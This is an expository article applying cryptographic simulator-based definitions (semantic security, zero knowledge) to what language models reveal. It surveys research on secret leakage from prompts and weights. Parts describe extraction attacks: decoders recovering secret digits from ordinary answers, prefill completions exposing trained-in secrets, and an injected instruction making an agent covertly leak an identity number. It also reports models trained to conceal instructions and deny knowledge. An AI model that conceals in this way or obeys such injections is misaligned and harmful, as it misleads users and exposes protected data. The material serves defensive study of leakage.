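# Simulator-based definitions of what an AI model may reveal: secrets, dangerous knowledge and privacy

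## How a simulator can define what a model may reveal

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using numerical settings, called weights, that training has fitted to an enormous body of writing. It also works from a prompt, the text it receives when it is used, which often includes standing instructions from the company that runs it. Both the weights and the prompt can hold information that the company wants to keep from users, such as a password in the instructions, a patient's record from the training data, or a method for growing a dangerous virus. Protecting this information requires a definition of what counts as revealing it. A rule that the model must never print a password is too weak, because the model can still convey it through hints, word choices and conspicuous omissions.

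A simulator-based definition compares a model's outputs with those of a simulator, a procedure that uses only the information the model may reveal, its permitted knowledge. The simulator has no access to the protected material, which may be a secret, a record, a work or a whole body of knowledge. If an observer could have got practically the same outputs from the simulator, the model's outputs revealed nothing beyond the permitted knowledge. Cryptographers have used definitions of this form since the 1980s. The main difficulty in applying them to language models is deciding what information the simulator should receive.

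### Semantic security

The idea grew out of a defect in early public-key encryption. Those schemes used functions that let anyone turn a message into a ciphertext (its scrambled form) but let only the holder of a private key turn it back. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that a ciphertext can reveal parts of a message even when the whole message is hard to recover. If the encryption function is fixed, even whether the ciphertext is an even number depends on the message. Their example was poker by telephone, where learning a hidden card's suit or colour spoils the game even if the player can't identify the card. Another researcher had already found a one-bit leak of this sort in a published scheme for such games.

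An earlier version of the work, Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), opens with the aim that an adversary who holds the ciphertext "cannot obtain any information about the cleartext". The 1984 paper opens with a relative aim, that whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about the message with the ciphertext, it can also efficiently compute without it. This property is called semantic security. To achieve it, Goldwasser and Micali encrypted each bit using coin tosses, so that 0 and 1 each have many possible encodings. An adversary who always guesses the most likely value of some feature of the message will be right a certain share of the time. Goldwasser and Micali proved that the ciphertext does not raise that share, assuming that a particular problem in number theory is hard.

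Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on the technique, that a comparison is needed because the observer may already know things about the message, so "nothing is learned" cannot be formalised directly. An eavesdropper who knows that the message is in English will still know it after seeing the ciphertext, but did not learn it from the ciphertext. In the formal definition, two parties try to guess the same fact about the message. One has the ciphertext and some side information, meaning whatever the observer knows from elsewhere. The other has only the side information and the length of the message. The scheme is secure if the second party succeeds almost as often as the first.

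The word "simulator" comes from the proof that a scheme meets the definition. In the proof, the second party encrypts a row of zeros of the right length, runs the first party's method on this dummy ciphertext and reports the result. As long as no efficient test can tell encrypted zeros from the encrypted message, the method must do about as well on the dummy. The second party needs the message's length to build the dummy, and ciphertexts generally reveal the length anyway, so the definition allows the second party to know it. This is a small case of declared leakage, which is information about the protected material that a definition openly gives the simulator because the task needs it.

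### Zero knowledge and the staged videotape

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) extended the comparison from single messages to conversations. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without conveying anything else. The verifier's view consists of all the messages exchanged and the verifier's own random choices. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, even one that breaks the protocol's rules, there is an efficient procedure that can use the statement alone to generate views that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones.

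Quisquater, Guillou and Berson explain the same idea with a story in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*. A cave forks into two passages, and a hidden wall between their far ends opens to magic words. Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words without letting anyone hear them. He walks alone down one passage. The reporter then comes to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out the side on which Mick must emerge. Mick does so forty times in a row, which someone who didn't know the words would manage about once in a trillion attempts. A reporter from a rival network then films a fake, using an actor who looks like Mick but doesn't know the words. Half the takes fail, so the reporter cuts them and keeps filming until there are forty good ones. In court, the judges and experts cannot tell the fake tape from the real one.

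A viewer can learn nothing about the magic words from the genuine tape that they could not learn from the fake. Suppose somebody claims a method for extracting the words, or any clue to them, from the genuine tape. If the method also works on the fake, the clue cannot have come from Mick's knowledge, because the people who made the fake had none of it. If the method works only on the genuine tape, it distinguishes the two tapes, which is impossible by assumption. This argument justifies defining "this teaches nothing about the secret" as "someone without the secret could have produced this". It applies to every method of analysis, including those not yet invented.

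A proof can convince the person who takes part in it even if anyone could fake a record of it. The first reporter had good reason to be convinced, having tossed the coin on the spot and allowed no second takes. The jealous reporter could edit out the failed takes. Lindell describes the mathematical counterpart of this editing, called rewinding, in which the simulator may return the verifier to an earlier state and try again until it gets questions it can answer. A real prover cannot do this.

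### The template for a model

To carry the definition over, let $s$ be the protected material, $k$ the permitted knowledge and $z$ the observer's side information. An observer $A$ questions the system and ends up with a view $V_A(s,k,z)$, which is a random quantity because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The system meets the definition with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if for every observer $A$ of the kind under consideration there is a simulator $S_A$ such that, for all $s$, $k$ and $z$ and every test $D$ that answers 0 or 1,

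$$\left|\Pr[D(V_A(s,k,z))=1]-\Pr[D(S_A(k,z))=1]\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

This means that a procedure that lacks $s$ could have produced something so similar to what the observer sees that no test separates the two by more than $\varepsilon$. The quantity on the left is the test's distinguishing advantage, which is 0 for a test that responds the same way to real and simulated views and 1 for a test that never errs.

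If a secret is a random four-digit code and $k$ and $z$ contain no information about it, a guess based on the simulator's output is right with probability $1/10{,}000$. If $D$ tests whether the guess equals the code, a guess based on the real view is right with probability at most $1/10{,}000+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that guess could still be right about once in a hundred times, which is about a hundred times as often as a lucky guess. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to be small compared with the chance of a lucky guess, so a value that suits a yes-or-no secret may be useless for a password.

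The inequality also implies that the real views for any two secrets differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the simulator's output is the same whichever secret is in place. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) uses a pairwise requirement of this kind to train AI agents, which are models that act through tools. It measures how well an observer can tell two worlds apart from everything visible. Conversely, if the views for any two passwords in a prompt are close, the same model with a dummy password can serve as the simulator, just as Lindell's simulator encrypts zeros. Knowledge in the weights can't be swapped so easily, and the obvious candidate for a simulator there is a reference model trained without the protected material.

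Anyone who applies the template must specify four things, starting with what is protected. A password or a single record is easy to delimit, but a body of knowledge such as hazardous biology blends gradually into textbook microbiology, so two careful people may draw its boundary in different places.

The choice of $k$ matters most, because a bad choice makes the definition useless. Every system passes if the simulator receives the secret, and no useful system passes if it receives too little. For example, an assistant that checks passwords must tell a user whether the one just typed is correct, and each "incorrect" rules out a candidate. Cryptographers therefore give the simulator whatever the task must disclose. Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, illustrates this with a secret ballot among a company's trustees. A unanimous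 result exposes every vote, which Beaver considers acceptable because the result would expose the votes however they were counted. As this example shows, a simulator-based guarantee limits what a system reveals beyond the permitted knowledge, but does not prevent harm that follows from the permitted knowledge alone.

The same choice includes how long the simulator may run. A number determines its prime factors, so anyone who has the number already has enough information to work them out. Goldwasser and colleagues still want a prover to withhold the factors, because the verifier could not have found them in any feasible time. Similarly, if the pieces of a dangerous biological method are scattered through published papers, a simulator with unlimited time to read and combine them might produce almost anything that a model could, and the definition would then forbid almost nothing.

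Mistakes about the observer's view can make a leaky system look safe. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a verifier picks a secret number $x$ and sends its square modulo $n$ (the remainder on division by $n$), and the prover replies with a randomly chosen square root $y$ of that number. Anybody could forge the two messages by choosing $y$ first and squaring it, so they seem to reveal nothing. But the verifier also knows $x$, and at least half the time $x$ and $y$ together yield a factor of $n$. For a language model, the view may include many answers, the time each one took, the probabilities the model assigned to each word, or the weights, which let an observer run and alter the model. The observer's behavior also matters. In another of their protocols, the verifier is supposed to send only numbers he has constructed himself, so that he already knows the answers the prover will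 give. A cheat who sends 42 instead may get an answer he could not have computed. Testing a model with ordinary, well-meant questions likewise fails to show what a dishonest user could learn from it.

Goldwasser and colleagues define three grades of closeness using a "judge" who receives a sample and has to say where it came from. Under exact equality, no number of samples or amount of time helps the judge. Under statistical closeness, the judge has unlimited time but a limited number of samples. Under computational closeness, both are limited. Encryptions of 0 and of 1 are only computationally close, because unlimited computing would eventually decrypt them. Ordinary model output is not protected by a hard mathematical problem, so statistical closeness is usually the safer standard for it.

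To illustrate statistical closeness, suppose a model holds a secret digit, 7, and a user asks it for a random digit. Training has left the model with a habit of avoiding the secret, so it picks evenly among the other nine digits. A simulator without the secret picks evenly among all ten. The best test on a single answer labels it "simulated" if it is a 7, which gives an advantage of 0.1. Yet none of the model's answers contains the secret, and someone reading them one by one would find nothing wrong. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found this sort of avoidance in commercial models.

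The main competing definition assesses each answer separately. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) uses a program, called a judge, to mark each output as a leak or not. It calls a model safe if no prompt in a stated set makes the probability of a marked output exceed a chosen threshold. The judge may recognise paraphrases, translations and codes, but it wrongly marks protected text that the user typed in and the model repeated, and it misses any leak that no efficient decoder recognises. The definition's practical advantage is that a single marked output proves leakage, and anyone can check that proof.

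Feng and Stiller show that certifying the absence of leaks is co-NP-complete, even for a model that answers without randomness. This means that in general no short, quickly checkable proof of safety exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They also planted secrets in models and recorded the response to all 4,096 prompts in a test set. Across the 30 cases that leaked, a random selection of 256 prompts would miss every leak about 41 per cent of the time. The simulator-based definition doesn't make safety easier to prove, because it also covers every observer. Cryptographers prove safety by showing that any successful observer could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Designers of language models can rarely do that, and their surest route is to build a system that never receives the secret and so is its own simulator.

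### Many answers

Composition describes how a guarantee for one answer changes when an observer collects many. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge through many repetitions, once they had allowed the verifier to keep information from earlier rounds. Their proof relies on a distinguishing advantage so small that it stays small when multiplied by the number of repetitions. This does not hold for a language model with a small but measurable leak. If each answer is within $\varepsilon$ of a simulated one, whatever came before it, then $n$ answers together are within $n\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound reaches 1 after a hundred answers and no longer guarantees anything.

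The same accumulation is easier to follow in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely, and a random four-digit code holds $\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3$ of them. Suppose that each answer from the model carries at most 0.1 bit about the code $S$, and that the answers $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are independent of one another given the code. Writing $I$ for the information that one quantity carries about another,

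$$I(S;Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\le\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(S;Z_i)\le 0.1\,n .$$

The first step is an inequality because hints can overlap, and two hints about the same digit together give less information than the sum of what each gives alone. Recovering the code without error requires all 13.3 bits, so $n$ must be at least 133. After 50 answers the observer has at most 5 bits, which leaves on average at least as much uncertainty as a choice among about 310 equally likely codes. For comparison, the digit-avoiding model reveals about 0.15 bit per answer.

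*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) contains the same rule, that the minimum number of queries is the secret's information content divided by the information leaked per answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a looser version that also covers attackers who sometimes err. For the four-digit code, it gives a minimum of about 123 queries.

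An observer may need more than the minimum of 133 questions, and one whose hints all concern the first digit will never recover the rest. If the answers are not independent, fewer than 133 may be enough. Suppose the first answer is a random four-digit number and the second is the sum of that number and the code, with any fifth digit dropped. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the code, but subtracting the first from the second reveals all of it. If the observer adapts each question to the previous answers, the minimum also depends on a stronger assumption, that no question at any stage can draw out more than 0.1 bit. A request to print 0 if the code's first digit is even and 1 if it is odd draws out a whole bit from a compliant model, and at that rate 14 well-chosen questions are enough.

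Kaneko and Baldwin tested the inverse relation between leakage and effort on seven models, using attacks that sought hidden instructions, harmful answers and articles the researchers had tried to make the models forget. For attackers who adapted their queries, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the measured leakage. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the word probabilities, and a few dozen when the model's full written reasoning was visible. A developer who shows users more of a model's workings therefore reduces the number of queries an attacker needs.

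### Other approaches, and the standing of the definition

Developers mostly rely on methods that do not use a simulator. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful or confidential. The material stays in the weights or the prompt, so the protection depends on the model recognising each dangerous request. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The natural way to test this is to compare it with a model that never had the data, but training such a model is very expensive for a large system. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a game. An adversary chooses two candidate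 records and a set of other records, receives a model trained on the set plus one of the candidates, and must guess which candidate was used. An elicitation attack is any method of getting protected material out of a model that should withhold it, from rewording a request to retraining the model on a few examples. Most of the evidence against refusal training and unlearning comes from such attacks, because a single success refutes a claim of secrecy.

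The word "simulator" also has an unrelated use in writing about language models. Some authors describe the model itself as a simulator of characters, on the theory that a system trained to continue all kinds of text can take on the voice of whoever might have written it. The cryptographic simulator is separate from the model and serves as a standard of comparison. For most purposes, it is enough to show that such a simulator could exist.

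Semantic security, zero knowledge and proof by simulation are settled parts of cryptography. Researchers have already applied some of this method to language models. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) proves by simulation that a server can run a model on an encrypted prompt and learn no more about the prompt than the declared leakage, though the theorem does not cover timing. For secrets in a prompt, Fairoze and colleagues have published a guessing game that measures how much better than chance an observer does. For copyrighted works, near access-freeness compares a model with one that had no access to the work.

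Other recent work combining cryptography and AI addresses different problems. Villa and colleagues define security games for AI systems but treat confidentiality as a condition that each output must satisfy, so their approach is closer to Feng and Stiller's judge than to a simulator. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether someone can check an AI's conclusion without seeing the confidential data behind it. They prove that this is impossible in general when the check depends on an outside source, such as a physician's judgement, but possible if the source signs its answers cryptographically. Their theorems do not limit what a model discloses in conversation.

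No published work appears to propose one simulator-based definition that covers secrets, personal data and dangerous knowledge. Such a definition applies the cryptographic definitions to all three. It is most speculative for hazardous biology, where the simulator would be a reference model and the permitted knowledge would be all of biology except the hazardous parts. No theorem yet shows that a deployed model meets such a standard.

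## Secrets a model is told to keep

Companies that deploy language models often put a secret in the prompt, such as an access code or a customer's account number, and instruct the model never to reveal it. This is the easiest case for a simulator-based definition and the easiest to test, since a researcher can change the secret and rerun the same model.

### Swapping the secret

For a secret in a prompt, the simulator can be the same model with the secret replaced by a dummy value chosen without looking at the secret. The model keeps its secret if, whatever the secret is and whatever the observer asks, no test separates the real outputs from the simulator's by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The permitted knowledge includes the rest of the prompt and the fact that a secret exists. A developer who wants to hide that fact too needs a stricter simulator, the same model with no secret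 in its prompt. The closest published version of this condition is in *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), which runs a model on a document with and without its sensitive words and keeps the output within a set distance of the run without them.

Some tasks cannot meet the condition as it stands. In a game of Hangman, the player must learn whether each guessed letter is in the hidden word, so the definition must give the simulator those replies as declared leakage. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model cannot get around this by having no hidden word. As long as two words still fit the visible conversation, some guess requires a different reply for each, and a model that works only from the visible conversation has no basis for choosing between the replies. Such a model is its own simulator and leaks nothing, but it cannot play reliably.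 The experiments on prompts below use requests unrelated to the secret, so their simulators need no declared leakage.

In most tests of secrecy, a judge, usually another language model, looks for the secret or a paraphrase of it in the output, and nothing is swapped. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, tested whether models that receive private information from several sources pass it on where they should not. Models still often disclose secrets outright. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), 296 of 363 models in one catalogue revealed a secret despite an instruction to protect it.

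A judge that only reads the text can raise false alarms. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, point out that a model may have already learned in training the information that appears in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the private fact that a patient takes aspirin after a heart attack, and the model tells another user that doctors often prescribe aspirin after heart attacks. A judge comparing the answer with the prompt might report a leak. Running the model without the patient's record would show that it gives the same answer.

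### Numbers recovered from ordinary answers

Fairoze and colleagues built their experiments around a guessing game. A challenger draws a prompt containing a secret. The observer sends the model requests, reads the answers and then guesses a yes-or-no fact about the prompt. Before the game, the observer may practise on the same public model with secrets they choose, to learn how different secrets change its answers. For numerical secrets, the observer instead guesses each digit, with a one-in-ten chance of getting it right by luck.

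Eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were tested with five direct attempts to extract each of four secrets. None of the 160 queries produced a disclosure, so a judge reading the replies would have passed every model.

The researchers then sent ordinary requests based on 18 templates, including lists of random numbers, recipes, quizzes and short creative paragraphs. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 random secrets and collected ten answers per secret and template. They trained small language models, called decoders, to work out the digits from the answers, and tested them on the tenth of the secrets they had kept out of training.

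The decoders recovered single-digit secrets perfectly from six of the eight models, and every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A blind guess at a four-digit secret succeeds once in ten thousand attempts. The decoders recovered the whole four-digit secret from Opus 82 per cent of the time when the observer adapted each request to the digits already inferred, and 44 per cent of the time with fixed requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed requests worked better, succeeding 44 per cent of the time compared with 23 per cent for adapted ones. With eight digits, the best result was 41 per cent of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the leading digits were the easiest to recover.

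These are best cases, since the researchers report the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score somewhat, but decoders trained on shuffled secrets scored at most 0.02 above chance, so selection cannot explain results this large. The two-digit test was also easier than it may seem, because all 63 distinct values in it had appeared in the training data and a decoder only had to recognise them. A real attacker could also train a decoder on all hundred values. In the four-digit test, only five of the 98 test values for the fixed requests had appeared in training, so the decoders must have learned something general about how digits affect the answers.

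An attacker needs to complete the practice phase only once per model. At list prices in August 2026, the practice queries cost about $134 for two-digit secrets on Opus and about $5,000 for the adaptive attack on four-digit secrets. The attacker can then use the resulting decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on that model, without having sent any practice queries to the victim's own system.

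Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, were more resistant than the others. The decoders never did better than chance on their secrets of four digits or more. But the decoders still identified 99 per cent of single-digit secrets on Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 per cent on GPT-5.4 nano, when they would have identified only 10 per cent from a simulator without the secret.

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether the secret leaks only through the numbers a model prints. They took 178 real user requests from a public collection and deleted every digit from the answers before analysing them. On Opus, a decoder using a numerical summary of each text's meaning still identified a single-digit secret 61 per cent of the time. On GPT-5.4 nano, a decoder using only features based on the response's length did so 26 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough because the test used only 80 episodes,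 but all six models leaked significantly through some feature other than digits. An operator therefore could not stop the leak by filtering numbers out of the answers.

The same method works on facts about people, though less well. The researchers gave Opus random selections from 15 remembered facts about one user and asked it to do routine writing tasks. They trained a classifier to tell from the resulting text whether a particular fact had been in the prompt. Its advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) was 0.319. A judge that looked for explicit mentions had an advantage of 0.058. If the simulator is the same model without the fact, the classifier's advantage rules out any tolerance $\varepsilon$ below about 0.32.

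The classifier is much less impressive at exposing one person. It flagged a fact about 64 per cent of the time when the fact was present and about 32 per cent when it was absent. When the researchers set it to raise no more false alarms than the judge's 2.4 per cent, it detected 14.0 per cent of the facts that were present, compared with 8.2 per cent for the judge. In one example, Opus wrote an email about a user's productivity that mentioned four days of leave for a court case, and both methods caught this. Only the classifier detected that the prompt also said the user had read two books about adoption, which the email never mentioned. Because the classifier raises so many false alarms, this success could be luck, so the averages are better evidence.

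According to Fairoze and colleagues, the attack on numbers works only if the observer knows the length of the secret and the prompt singles out a particular value for protection. The observer must also be able to identify the model and query it freely, although decoders trained on one model worked partly on some others. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended and conversational requests leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The secrets were uniformly random, unlike many real PINs, and the study did not try to recover secrets written in free text. However, the observers saw only text, without the word probabilities that let Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks use fewer queries. The researchers also found that an attacker who plants instructions for an AI agent can make it covertly pass on a full identity number that it withholds when asked directly, which is one reason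 to keep such values out of the model altogether.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

A likely cause of the leaks is what Fairoze and colleagues call suppression, a model's systematic avoidance of the value it has to protect. Avoidance can reveal a secret completely. In a two-digit version of the earlier example, where a model avoided its secret digit, the model lists random numbers from 00 to 99 on request, choosing with equal probability among the 99 values other than its secret. An observer who crosses off each value that appears will eventually be left with only the secret.

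The first number is always new. When $k$ of the 99 printable values have yet to appear, each further number has a chance of $k/99$ of being one of them, so the observer waits for $99/k$ numbers on average. The average total is

$$\frac{99}{99}+\frac{99}{98}+\cdots+\frac{99}{1}=99H_{99}\approx 513,$$

where $H_{99}\approx 5.18$ is the 99th harmonic number, the sum of the fractions $1/1$ to $1/99$. At 20 numbers per answer, that is about 26 answers. The observer can make a good guess well before then, since after 300 numbers only about six candidates remain on average.

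The best test on a single number has an advantage of only 0.01, and each number carries only $\log_2(100/99)\approx 0.0145$ bits of information about the 6.64-bit secret. An observer therefore needs at least about 458 numbers on average to identify the secret, so crossing off values is close to the best possible method.

Real models do not choose numbers evenly, which can make the secret easier to find. Suppose a model never prints its secret number, writes each list independently, and includes 47 in nine lists out of ten when 47 is not the secret. If 47 is not the secret, the probability that it is missing from three lists in a row is one in a thousand. Seeing three such lists therefore raises the odds that 47 is the secret from 1:99 to about 10:1.

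To measure suppression, Fairoze and colleagues compared how often a model printed its $N$-digit secret with how often chance would produce it:

$$\text{suppression}=1-\frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}} .$$

The result is 0 if the secret appears as often as chance predicts and 1 if it never appears. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, so models that avoided their secrets more almost always leaked more. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Among the three leakiest models the correlation was 0.50, but three data points are too few to support a conclusion. Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 although it suppressed its secret slightly less.

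Better evidence comes from prompts that contained several numbers, only one of which the model had to protect. In the models that leaked, the decoders recovered the protected number far above chance and the unprotected numbers only at chance. The leak therefore comes from protecting the number, not from its presence in the prompt. Suppression does not fully explain the leak, because it does not directly account for the information that remained after the researchers deleted every digit.

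If avoidance causes the leak, a more forceful instruction can make it worse. The researchers tested five wordings of the instruction on two-digit secrets. The decoder got 64 per cent of Opus's digits right under a long formal policy forbidding any disclosure, 43 per cent under the wording it was trained on, and 5 per cent under a short request to keep the number private, where chance would give 10 per cent. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The low scores do not prove that a casual instruction is safe, because a decoder trained on answers given under it might do better. But Opus also suppressed the number very little under the casual wordings, as expected if avoidance causes the leak.

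Training had a similar effect in OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. If a two-digit secret does not leak at all, the decoder is left with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. With the version that had no instruction training, the decoder was left with 2.91 bits, so more than half of the information had already leaked. With the final version it was left with 1.37 bits, so later training increased the leak.

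Under the simulator condition, a model that keeps a two-digit secret perfectly must still print it about once in every hundred random numbers, as it would any other value. A judge that searches for the secret would report each occurrence as a leak, although a reader has no way to tell that the number is special. Fairoze and colleagues likewise conclude that a defence must make a model's outputs nearly independent of the protected value. They suggest that training could achieve this for short numbers, where developers can list every possible secret. They do not know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the possibilities.

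### Stories written around a secret word

Words in a prompt can affect what a model writes even when they have nothing to do with the task. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) found this in 13 models and called it semantic leakage. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether it also happens when the model is told to hide the word. Holtzman and West gave models a secret word such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model was then shown two stories written with different secret words and asked to pick the one that went with a given word, which random guessing would get right half the time.

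None of the stories contained its secret word, but the themes often revealed it. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a story about an old stringed instrument and its bow. In another version of the test, the researchers told the models to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. The table gives the percentage of correct choices under each instruction.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid related themes |
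|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

A score far below 50 per cent also indicates a leak. When GPT-5.4 tried to avoid related themes, its stories resembled the secret so much less than other stories did that the guesser guessed wrong 91 per cent of the time. An observer who had learned this from practice could reverse every guess and be right just as often. The simulator condition covers scores both above and below 50 per cent, because it limits the size of the difference in either direction.

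Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an unusually clear example of an absence that reveals a secret. Under the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "bracket". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read the other stories could identify the secret from the missing lighthouse, as an observer could from a missing number.

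Hiding the theme did help against an observer with no list of candidate words. With up to 20 guesses per story, the guessers named the secret in 45 of 210 cases under the weaker instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. How much a story reveals therefore depends heavily on side information. It also depends on the reader, since Opus matched words to DeepSeek's stories 87 per cent of the time and DeepSeek itself did so 78 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's near-chance score under the stronger instruction may likewise reflect a weak reader rather than stories that reveal nothing about the word.

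Instructions affected stories differently from numbers. When the prompt gave a word without asking for secrecy, the guessers scored between 97 and 100 per cent on four of the five models tested this way. A mild instruction not to reveal the word reduced this by 20 to 27 points for three of them and from 99 per cent to 42 for GPT-5.4. On the fifth model, Opus, the guessers scored 78 per cent with or without that instruction. A model probably treats a lone word in a prompt as a suggested topic and so tends to write towards it. A mild instruction would weaken this tendency, and a strong one would make the story steer away from the word. A model asked for a random number has no such tendency to begin with, so stronger instructions would only add avoidance.

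Larger models leaked more. In Meta's Llama family, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) leaked nothing the test could detect, while the guesser scored 84 per cent on a model with 70 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the guesser's score rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters to between 83 and 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to their prompts and write more varied text, which gives the secret more choices to influence.

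The results for short jokes support the idea that variety matters. The guessers scored between 46 and 55 per cent on them, close to chance, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Opus told the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

The jokes may still have revealed that a secret existed. Without a secret word, Opus told a different joke, about a library, all 15 times, but it told that joke for only four of the secret words. Someone who heard the joke about atoms could therefore infer that the prompt contained a secret, but would learn little about which word it was. The jokes come close to meeting the condition in which the simulator gets a dummy word, but clearly fail the stricter one in which it gets no secret. The two prompts also differed in their other wording, so something other than the secret word may have changed the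 joke.

Holtzman and West also tried giving each model a decoy word to concentrate on instead of the secret. With Llama 4, this reduced detection of the real secret to 51 per cent, while the guesser detected the decoy 71 per cent of the time. For most of the other models, the shift was only partial. All of the secrets were single English words and the outputs were mostly creative writing, so the results are little evidence of how much a routine business document would reveal. Five-paragraph essays clearly leaked the secret for only one of five models.

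### Secrets trained into the weights

A model can also learn a secret through training, so the prompt may contain nothing to swap. The simulator is then a model trained in the same way on a different secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created three kinds of secret-keeping model to test auditing methods, which are ways of finding out what a model is hiding.

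The "Taboo" models gave hints about a particular word but never said it. The "User Gender" models answered questions as if the user were a woman (or, in other versions, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. The "Secret Side Constraint" model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction said. Training taught this model to obey such instructions and conceal them, but did not teach it the secret itself.

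None of these models could meet the simulator condition on every question, because each had to use its secret. Hints about gold differ from hints about the moon, and a user who collects enough of them will work out the answer. A definition would have to treat the hints as declared leakage and require that nothing else reveal the word. The researchers did something similar by testing ordinary questions separately from direct demands for the secret. They assumed that a refusal reveals nothing about the secret. The results on prompts give some reason to check this assumption by comparing refusals from models with different secrets.

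The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange and the output of one auditing method, then guessed the secret. When the exchange was a direct demand for the secret, the most successful methods had the secret-keeping model continue a passage that the auditor had begun. They uncovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time for the User Gender and Secret Side Constraint models. Developers train such a model to keep the secret when it replies as an assistant, and this training may not carry over when the model completes other kinds of text. These methods mostly failed on the Taboo models, although combinations of methods worked notably better.

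Other methods used the model's activations, which are the intermediate results of its calculations. They helped the auditor in most settings, but less than the completion methods did. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of the secret. As a control, the researchers took the same kinds of readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret. Those readings did not help with the Taboo and User Gender models, so the useful signal came from the training and not from the auditor's general knowledge.

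An earlier draft reported much stronger results from activations on the Taboo models. The researchers traced this to the models' training data, which was almost entirely about the secret and left unusually obvious patterns. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation removed the artefact. The success of an audit on a deliberately constructed model can therefore depend on how the model was built.

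Whether a model counts as keeping its secret also depends on what the observer can see and do. A User Gender model appears secure to someone who only asks it directly, but it reveals the secret to someone who can write the opening of its reply. A person with the weights can do both and can also read the activations. The weights reveal at least as much as the answers, because anyone with the weights can produce the answers. The lower scores for methods based on activations therefore reflect the current state of those methods.

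Better tools have already changed some of these results, so a model that passes an audit today may fail one next year even if the model hasn't changed. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain questions about another model's activations. On the same types of secret-keeping model, their method identified 21 per cent of Taboo words, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method using activations. It raised accuracy on the Secret Side Constraint from 52 to 59 per cent, and matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of model.

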